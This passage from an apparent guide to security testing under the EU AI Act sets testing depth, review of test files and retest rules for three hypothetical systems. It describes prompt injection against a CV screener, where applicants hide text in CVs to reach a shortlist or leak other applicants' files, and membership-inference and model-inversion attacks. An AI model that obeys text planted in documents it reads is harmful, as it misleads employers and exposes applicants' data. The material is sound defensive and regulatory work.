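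The method in ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) combines the time limit with a rating of the attacker. The evaluators list every way into the product, add the weaknesses already known in it and in similar products, and try the easiest attacks first, changing the plan as they learn more. An attack counts as complete only if it compromises an asset on the agreed list. The evaluators score each complete attack with a table close to that of Common Criteria, though it gives 2 points for specialised software instead of 4. The product fails if any successful attack scores 13 or less.

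All three attacks in the table above would fall under that line. The French certificate corresponds to the "high" assurance level in EN 17640, but it doesn't necessarily cover a High attacker, who would need 20 points or more. CEN doubts that a fixed-time scheme can deal with even Moderate attackers, because evaluators would need detailed documents to keep up with them. ANSSI also warns that such an evaluation can't guarantee the absence of exploitable weaknesses.

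Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) runs a similar accelerated scheme, the Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung. According to the French test laboratory Oppida, the BSI recognises the French certificate, so agencies in different countries can accept each other's time-limited tests.

A fixed budget suits prompt injection testing well. People find injections that automated searches miss, so a skilled tester can find a lot in a week on System A. Each failed attempt can suggest a new wording, and the tester needs little more than an account. The provider also knows the cost before testing starts. But an inexperienced tester could spend the same week and produce a clean report on a weak product, so the rule would have to specify what experience the tester needs. EN 17640 does this by describing the competence required for each task.

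Days are a poor measure of testing depth for System B, because the test depends mainly on how many shadow models the bank trains. If each model takes six minutes to train, 256 models take about 26 hours. If each takes eight hours, they take 85 days on one machine, or just over five on 16 machines. A tester allowed ten days might therefore test a model that trains quickly very well and one that trains slowly very poorly. The regulator should instead set the number of shadow models and test records, and let the provider decide how many computers to use. For System C, the regulator should set both an amount of computation and a number of staff days, because computers run the inversion attacks and people have to compare the faces.

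Another rule worth borrowing from the French scheme lets an evaluator fail a product if the evaluator isn't certain that the list of known weaknesses is complete, including those in parts from other suppliers. The evaluator may also fail a product if the list is too long to analyse in the time available. If System A's provider couldn't tell its testers which version of the language model they were attacking, or whether the developer was filtering their inputs, a similar rule would let the testers stop and report a failure. That would give the provider a strong reason to get the information from its supplier before the test.

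### Exercises led by threat intelligence

The EU already requires a more realistic kind of test in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, financial companies selected by the authorities must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the company and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against live systems that support critical or important functions, without the knowledge of most of the company's staff. The detailed rules require the attack phase to last at least twelve weeks. A company may use its own testers under certain conditions, but it must use outside testers for at least every third test, and the largest banks must always use them.

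The bank would learn a lot about the surroundings of System B from this method. The red team might find that a broker's password gives access to far more than credit scores. But it might never try membership inference, because an attacker who wants to know who borrowed from the bank would probably look for the customer database first. The exercise could therefore succeed without testing the model.

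Threat intelligence can also miss attacks. Membership inference can use ordinary queries and leave no recognisable trace of an attack, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Evidence does exist for System A. Zhang and colleagues found that applicants who hide text in CVs mostly hide keywords. A tester should include such text, but if the tester relied on threat intelligence alone to set the depth, the test would miss applicants who start practising with better tools next year.

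Timing is another obstacle. Threat-led tests attack a system in use, with its real staff and defences, but conformity assessment comes before sale or use. The method fits better once System B is running, when the bank could include the system in an exercise that DORA requires anyway. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls cybersecurity threats "risk multipliers" for AI and argues for coordination between the Act and laws such as DORA. A shared exercise would be a practical first step towards that. For a company the size of System A's provider, a twelve-week attack on live customers' systems would be disproportionate.

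### Leaving the choice to the provider

Without a more specific rule, the provider chooses the depth and has to defend it. Teichmann's reading of the Act offers a way to judge that defence. It applies a principle from safety engineering that a company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The provider must therefore make a small software change that prevents a serious failure, but may leave a tiny risk and explain why if removing it would cost an enormous sum or make the system useless.

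For testing, this means asking what another round would add. If 3,000 searches for a leak fail instead of 300, the upper limit on the success rate falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If a program runs the searches, the extra cost may be small compared with the harm of exposing applicants' files. But if testers have already found a text that usually moves a CV onto the shortlist, another 3,000 tests would only measure a known fault more precisely, and the provider would do better to spend the money on fixing it.

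ALARP is Teichmann's interpretation and does not appear in the Act. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", without mentioning cost. Read strictly, this could mean that a provider must take every feasible precaution, however expensive. Teichmann responds that the Act also requires "appropriate" measures, that its recitals call for proportionate ones, and that the remaining risk has to be acceptable rather than zero. That reading seems right, at least for testing, because there is always another attack to try, so a duty to run every feasible test could never be completed.

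His reading also implies that the acceptable remaining risk should shrink as the state of the art advances, so a depth of testing that was reasonable in 2027 may no longer be so two years later. A provider that does the bare minimum while its competitors do more risks a finding that its measures are inappropriate. The size of the company doesn't enter directly into the comparison, because a rejected applicant loses the same interview whether the software came from a start-up or a multinational.

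Comparison with competitors is difficult, however, because companies rarely publish their attack tests. With little to compare against, an authority in one country might accept 100 attempts while another demands 10,000. A duty to justify is the most flexible of the six approaches and works best for new attacks, but it can't ensure that providers are treated equally unless they all start from the same minimum.

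### A worked set of tiers

The tiers below are this reference's own and don't come from any law, standard or scheme. Each tier describes an attacker and sets a minimum amount of testing, and which tier applies depends on exposure and severity. Exposure is *wide* if the attack is open to people whom the provider and deployer can't select or cut off, and *narrow* otherwise. Harm is *lasting* if it can't largely be put right afterwards. A leaked diagnosis or face is lasting harm because nobody can take it back, whereas an employer can rerun a ranking of applicants, though possibly too late for one of them.

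| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Narrow exposure and reversible harm | Wide exposure or lasting harm | Wide exposure and lasting harm |
| Access, all attacks | What an ordinary user sees | The best access an outsider could realistically get, plus a description of the defences | As tier 2, plus the model's parameters wherever the provider can obtain them |
| Prompt injection, as for System A | Published attacks, 60 automated searches of 100 tries each, and 2 person-days of testing by hand | 300 searches of 100 tries each, and 10 person-days by specialists | 300 searches of 1,000 tries each, and up to 60 person-days by specialists |
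| Membership inference, as for System B | 16 shadow models and 1,000 non-members | 128 shadow models and 10,000 non-members | As tier 2, run three times with new training sets, with separate results for the most exposed people |
| Model inversion, as for System C | One attack on 60 people, scored by an automatic judge | Two attacks on 200 people, with people checking a sample | Two attacks on 300 people, plus one designed for the product's defences, with human line-ups |
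| Testers | The provider's staff, but not those who built the defences | At least one outside specialist | An outside laboratory that chooses the attacks |

The amounts follow from what each test can show. If 60 independent searches all fail, the success rate for such searches is probably below 5%; if 300 fail, it is probably below about 1%. For membership inference, Hayes and colleagues found that adding shadow models beyond about 128 helped little in their experiments, so tier 3 puts the effort into repeated runs, which show which customers are consistently exposed. The 60 person-days match the French maximum, which ANSSI chose for conventional products, so a regulator should treat the figure as a starting point and revise it when results from AI tests are available.

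System A belongs in tier 2 for changes to the shortlist, because any applicant can attempt them but the employer can rerun the ranking. Leaks of other applicants' CVs belong in tier 3, because any applicant can attempt to cause one and it can't be undone. The provider can avoid most of the tier 3 work by scoring each CV in a separate request and blocking access to other files, since it then only has to check that the software enforces this separation. Tiers should be set for each outcome instead of for the whole product because this rewards a safer design with a shorter test.

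System B is also in tier 2 because, although the harm is lasting, the bank chooses its brokers and can close their accounts. If the bank put exact scores on a public website, the system would move to tier 3. System C is in tier 3 because thieves could attack a copied program for as long as they like. It would drop to tier 2 if the provider kept the model on its own server and answered queries only from known stadiums. None of the three is in tier 1, which would suit a tool that ranks current employees for training courses using facts the personnel department types in.

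These boundaries are as open to argument as the points in Common Criteria. They would also go further than the Act in one respect, because the Act doesn't require System A's provider to hire anyone from outside under internal control. The case for doing so is that people who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

### Whether small companies can pay

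Published figures indicate the effort involved but not the total price. Computer time can be cheap. A bank could train 128 small shadow models in about 13 hours, and Ahmed and colleagues spent at most about $120 per model on continuation requests for the first *Harry Potter* book. People cost more. The prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest came to $20,000, not counting the organisers' own work. For System A, tier 2 includes 10 person-days of specialist work, a sixth of the French maximum.

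That may still be a serious expense for a company with five employees. The Act requires notified bodies' fees to take account of small providers' needs, but this doesn't help System A's provider, which assesses itself and pays its testers directly. Small companies' systems should still be tested as deeply as others, because the risk to applicants doesn't depend on the provider's turnover. Shared tools would be a fairer way to reduce the expense. Tamponi and colleagues want their proposed repository of test methods to include benchmarks and sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out a system. If it also held maintained attack programs, each company would pay only for adapting them to its own product. CEN suggests a similar shift in fixed-time schemes, which can reduce the burden on manufacturers by giving more of the work to the laboratory and the certification body.

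### What the Commission could do before December 2027

Waiting for the harmonised standard, prEN 18282, may not settle how deep the testing should go. Its section on acceptance criteria is so short that it may well leave providers to set their own, with no guidance on depth. The standard may also take effect only months before the rules apply. There are still fair reasons to wait. Experts and national bodies have been working on the standard for years, and a rival set of numbers could force companies to test twice. Early rules might also fix methods that researchers soon abandon.

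Common specifications would set the depth of testing most clearly, because providers could rely on them for a presumption of conformity and every authority would start from the same text. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, objects that the Commission would consult only an advisory body and then decide the content alone, without expert groups or the public. She also points out that the Act sets no date for revising the specifications, so they could become outdated as attack methods change.

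She was writing about a draft of the Act, and the objection about participation is somewhat too strong for the law as it stands. Article 41 requires a committee of member states to vote on common specifications. It also requires the Commission to repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, which limits how outdated they can become. But a vote by governments does not replace review by people who know how to attack a language model. If the Commission adopts common specifications, it should publish a draft for comment and schedule revisions, perhaps every twelve months for the injection tests and less often for membership inference.

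Guidelines with a minimum depth would be quicker to issue and easier to correct. They wouldn't bind anyone, so a provider with an unusual product could depart from them and explain why. But authorities could depart from them too, so a company that had followed them would have no guarantee that its testing would be accepted. Providers might also treat the minimum as their whole duty. The guidelines could reduce this risk by requiring testers to continue if the attack success rate is still rising when they reach the minimum.

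Providers know their products best, and any minimum depth of testing will be wrong for some systems. These are reasons to set no minimum and let providers justify the depth they choose. The argument is strongest when a notified body reads the justification before sale, but it is weak for the seven Annex III areas under internal control, where nobody outside the company has to see the justification until an authority asks.

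The best choice for now is guidelines that set a minimum depth of testing for each tier and require providers to justify anything less. The Commission could publish them early in 2027, in time for providers to plan their tests, and explain each number so that others can challenge it. If the standard is delayed again or gives no guidance on depth, the Commission could use the guidelines, which would already have been tested, as a draft for common specifications.

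## Judging the test file and testing again after changes

After testing, someone has to read the results and accept or reject them. For System C, the stadium's face-recognition system, that person will probably work for a notified body. For System A, the job-application screener, and System B, the credit-scoring model, the only person who reads the results before sale works for the provider.

### What the file must contain

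Annex IV sets the contents of the technical documentation. On cybersecurity it requires only the "cybersecurity measures put in place", so a provider could meet that point with a list of filters. A separate point on testing is more demanding and requires the provider to describe its test procedures, test data and metrics, and to include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because this covers all reports, a provider that ran a test five times and passed once has to file the four failures too. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system, describe its risk management, identify the versions of the system and its software, and record the relevant changes it makes over the system's life.

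*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has cybersecurity test evidence, from matters of judgement, such as whether the protections are strong enough for the context. Its examples of evidence are penetration tests and vulnerability scans, but a provider could have both without anyone having attacked the model. A provider that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

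### What a notified body can demand

In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Annex VII gives a notified body several ways to check a provider's tests:

- It can require further evidence or further tests.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant, as far as its task requires, including by remote connection.
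- It gets access to the trained model and its parameters if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request.

The body must run its own tests when the evidence is inadequate, so it can't just note that System C's provider used a weak inversion attack and issue the certificate anyway. The condition on access to the model is awkward for inversion, though, because a thief who copies the stadium's software has the parameters, and no number of queries from outside can show what that thief could do. The body can give this as its reason for needing the model, but the provider would save time by offering access at the start.

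A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and attacks change faster than that. The notified body must audit the provider periodically during that time and may run additional tests as part of those audits. It must also give relevant information about negative assessment results to other notified bodies that assess the same types of system. If one face-recognition product fails its assessment because of an attack, those bodies could then test similar products for the same weakness.

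### What internal control leaves unchecked

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own documentation, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. The annex doesn't require a second person to repeat an attack. The public can't check the attack tests either. Providers register most Annex III systems in an EU database with their declaration of conformity and instructions for use, but the entry contains no test results. An employer therefore can't use it to compare how two screening tools withstood attack.

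A market surveillance authority can later examine the system more closely. Under Article 21, it can make a reasoned request for all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity, and for the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them. Article 74 also gives it access to the training, validation and testing data, and to the source code if the authority needs it and other checks have proved insufficient.

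These powers are useful only where an authority exists to use them. According to a Politico report relayed in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), sixteen member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Six of them, including Austria and Belgium, had still not chosen one, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions. System A's internal reviewer may therefore be the only person to read the file for years. The provider should choose somebody who didn't build the defences and has the power to delay the release.

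### What research on assessment offers

Two recent papers propose ways for a reviewer to check compliance with the Act's general duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the duties into eleven requirements and assigns verification methods to each. It classifies each method as either a test or a control, such as a documented procedure, and records whether the method applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

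This classification can expose gaps quickly. If all the evidence for System A concerns processes rather than the final product, nobody has shown what happens when an applicant uploads a CV. But for robustness to attacks, the mapping has only one method, red teaming. The check is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities, so a provider that spent an afternoon trying published injections could answer yes.

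*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distinction between tests, which record how a system behaved under certain conditions, and audits, which judge whether the evidence supports a specific claim. The claim has to identify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. "System A is robust" identifies only the system. A reviewer can compare the results with a claim such as "Text planted by an applicant with a trial account raises the chance of reaching the shortlist in version 2.4 by less than five percentage points."

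The paper draws 43 audit requirements from 74 publications, which 128 practitioners rated. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains. This requirement is relevant to System A, whose provider depends on another company's model. The ratings show that practitioners find the requirements relevant and practical, but nobody has yet tested whether following them helps auditors catch more weak systems.

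### A reading order for the file

A reader who starts with the attack success rate may be reassured by a number before learning what it measures. It is better to leave the numbers until near the end:

1. *Version and boundary.* The tested version should be the one for sale, with all its components. A weak file reports a test of the language model or face model alone.
2. *Attacks left out.* Each exclusion needs a reason that the reader can check against the design. "Not applicable" is no reason.
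3. *The attacker.* A file with only public attacks, or with testers who knew nothing about the defences, says little about a determined attacker. The reader should also look for a run with the defences off, which shows whether the attacks worked at all.
4. *Dates.* The reader compares the dates of the tests with the list of changes. If the provider switched on or adjusted a defence after testing, the results describe a different product.
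5. *Data.* In a membership inference test, members and non-members should come from one random split. If they differ in date or origin, the reader should ask how well someone could tell them apart without the model.
6. *Numbers.* Every rate needs a definition of success, a number of attempts and an interval.
7. *Fixes.* A fault marked "resolved" needs a new attack on the corrected version. Repeating the original text shows only that the provider has blocked that text.

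### A flawed extract for System A

This invented extract would look respectable to a hurried reader:

> In March we tested System A with 500 prompt injections from a public benchmark, through the model developer's programming interface. The language model followed 4 of them (0.8%). We then installed a filter for suspicious text. Data leakage is not relevant because we do not train the model. Because a recruiter makes every final decision, the remaining risk is low and System A meets Article 15.

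| Wording | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| "In March" | Which versions of System A and the language model? Who signed the report, and what has changed since? |
| "500 prompt injections from a public benchmark" | Did any of them target CV screening? Did anyone revise an attack after it failed? How many different templates lay behind the 500? |
| "using the model developer's programming interface" | Why not upload CVs through the application form? Which prompts, filters and file converter did this bypass? |
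| "followed 4 of them (0.8%)" | Did any CV reach the shortlist? What limit did the provider set before testing? |
| "then installed a filter" | Do the four successful texts still work? Does a reworded version get through? How many honest CVs does the filter flag? |
| "Data leakage is not relevant" | Can the model read other applicants' CVs from a database? |
| "a recruiter takes every final decision" | Does the recruiter see anyone below the shortlist? |

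The 0.8% figure is imprecise even as a measurement of the model. Four successes in 500 independent attempts give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2%, and the interval is wider if the 500 attempts came from a few templates. The count also includes only cases where the model obeyed an instruction, so it would miss a compliment or a hidden keyword that raised an applicant's rank.

The reviewer should refuse this evidence, although it doesn't show that System A is weak. The provider added the filter after testing, so the evidence contains no results for the product on sale. The reviewer should first request a matched-CV test of the current version through the upload form, including reworded versions of the four successful texts. That would answer most of the questions in the table, and the provider could run a small version in a few days.

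### Who is competent to test

Finding a qualified notified body may be difficult. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certification body accredited for AI biometric systems under the Act. Its accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council covers emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and remote biometric systems such as System C.

Accreditation alone does not make a company a notified body. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that a member state must also tell the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the body. The designation covers only certain types of AI system, which the 2026 amendments list in a new *Annex XIV*. Providers should therefore check that a body's designation covers their type of system.

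A reliable count of the bodies designated so far is hard to find. According to the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must publish a list and keep it up to date, so a provider should consult that list rather than press releases. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the rules apply to those products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates are fixed. System C's provider should approach a body well before December 2027.

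Designation also doesn't guarantee that a notified body is skilled in every type of attack. Products like System A go through internal control, so notified bodies have less reason to hire prompt injection specialists. A body can subcontract this work if the provider agrees, but it keeps full responsibility and must be able to judge what the subcontractor did. A Commission memorandum, available on the EU interparliamentary platform IPEX, lists planned guidelines on the competence of assessment bodies. Those guidelines would be a good place to require experience with each attack family.

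TÜV SÜD, another German testing company, announced in October 2026 that it would accept test evidence from the software company QuantPi. TÜV SÜD said that few established procedures produce statistically valid and traceable results for AI. QuantPi's method works without access to a model's parameters or training data, so it is practical for bought-in models. But the partnership concerns the reliability of machines, and a statistical guarantee about ordinary conditions doesn't hold against an attacker who searches for the worst input. A reviewer should not accept such a result as a test for model inversion or prompt injection.

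Independence is desirable, but an outside tester isn't automatically independent. A laboratory that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to test less rigorously, and a provider can restrict its access or stop the work early. An employee on a separate team knows the product better and may find more. The most important considerations are who chose the attacks, who decided when to stop, and whether the testers signed the report before the provider could edit it. In the higher depth tiers, the outside testers should make those decisions themselves.

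### When a change calls for a new assessment

A *substantial modification* is a change after sale or first use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system.

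Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through a case very like System A. A retailer buys a tool that the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr finds smaller changes less clear:

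- using the tool for all job roles
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off
- replacing the underlying language model with a newer version

Schnurr says the answer for the new model depends on whether the update was anticipated in the initial assessment. When he wrote in June 2026, the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

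For security, the definition is circular in practice. Whether a new model affects compliance depends partly on how it responds to attacks, which nobody knows until someone tests it. A provider therefore can't skip the test by calling a new model a minor change, because it needs at least a short test to find out whether the change is minor.

Annex IV lets a provider describe planned changes in advance, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. System A's provider can commit in advance to a test, with a set limit, that every new version must pass. "The model may be updated from time to time" is too vague to count as a plan. If a notified body is involved, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

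Changes outside the product can also matter. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set its alarms. A planned update to the first can make the second less reliable, even though the second has not been changed. Similarly, if an employer connects System A to an assistant that schedules interviews, planted text that survives in a summary could reach software that sends e-mail.

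### Triggers and reduced retests

The triggers and amounts of testing below are this reference's own. They call for testing more often than the law requires a new assessment, but each round of testing takes much less work.

| | Prompt injection, as for System A | Membership inference, as for System B | Model inversion, as for System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest after | A new model version, system prompt, filter, file converter, tool or data source | Retraining, new input fields or more detailed scores | Retraining, new people in the training data, a new template format or more detailed outputs |
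| Reduced retest | Every text that has ever succeeded, ten runs each, then 60 fresh searches of 100 tries | 16 shadow models and 10,000 newly held-out customers, plus a check of those most exposed last time | The strongest earlier attack on 60 people, including new ones, plus an attack that compares the old and new versions |
| Go straight to the full test if | A new tool or data source gives the model access to other applicants' files | The bank opens exact scores to the public | The model moves from the provider's server to customers' computers |

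A new system prompt is on the list because it often contains the instructions for handling untrusted text, and a change meant to improve the tone of summaries could weaken those instructions. A new tool changes the worst thing an attack can do, so the tester should also repeat the direct check of the software's restrictions. A new data source may add a channel for planted text, which means repeating the scoping work before retesting. Employers can change the shortlist cut-off themselves, so the provider should cover the permitted range of settings in the original test rather than retest for every customer.

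A reduced retest usually detects large changes but often misses small ones. Suppose attacks on the assessed version succeeded in 15% of searches, and the rule is to run the full test if 15 or more of the 60 new searches succeed. An unchanged system would trigger the full test about 3% of the time. The retest would detect a rise to 30% about five times in six, but a rise to 20% only about one time in five. Several small rises could therefore pass unnoticed, so the provider should always compare with the version it originally assessed, not the previous one, and repeat the full test at least once a year.

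The baseline also has to come from the same kind of test as the retest. An attack with 16 shadow models usually finds less than one with 128, so a bank that compared the two might mistake a weaker attack for a safer model. The bank should run the reduced test once on the assessed version and keep that result for later comparisons. System C's provider should do likewise, using the same image generator and judge each time.

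### Learning from use

Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs correction. The technical documentation must include a plan for it. For System A, monitoring could track how many CVs contain text that recruiters can't see, and which trial accounts upload the same CV dozens of times. For System B, it could flag brokers who query people without submitting loan applications. Monitoring can't replace testing for membership inference, because the attack can look like ordinary use.

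Deployers must monitor the system too. If an employer has reason to think that System A presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. It must keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months. An applicant's manipulation could easily be discovered after six months, so the provider should recommend a longer period where data protection law allows.

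A *serious incident* includes any malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The deployer must report it immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. A leak of other applicants' CVs would probably qualify. A single manipulated shortlist is less certain to qualify, but the provider should investigate it the same way even if nobody has to report it.

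After a confirmed attack, the provider should find out whether its original test could have caught it. If the test covered that kind of attack but used too few attempts, the next test needs more. If the attack came through a channel the provider had marked as irrelevant, the test's scope was wrong, and the provider should check every other product that relied on the same reasoning. In either case, the provider should add the text of the successful attack to the collection it reruns after every change.
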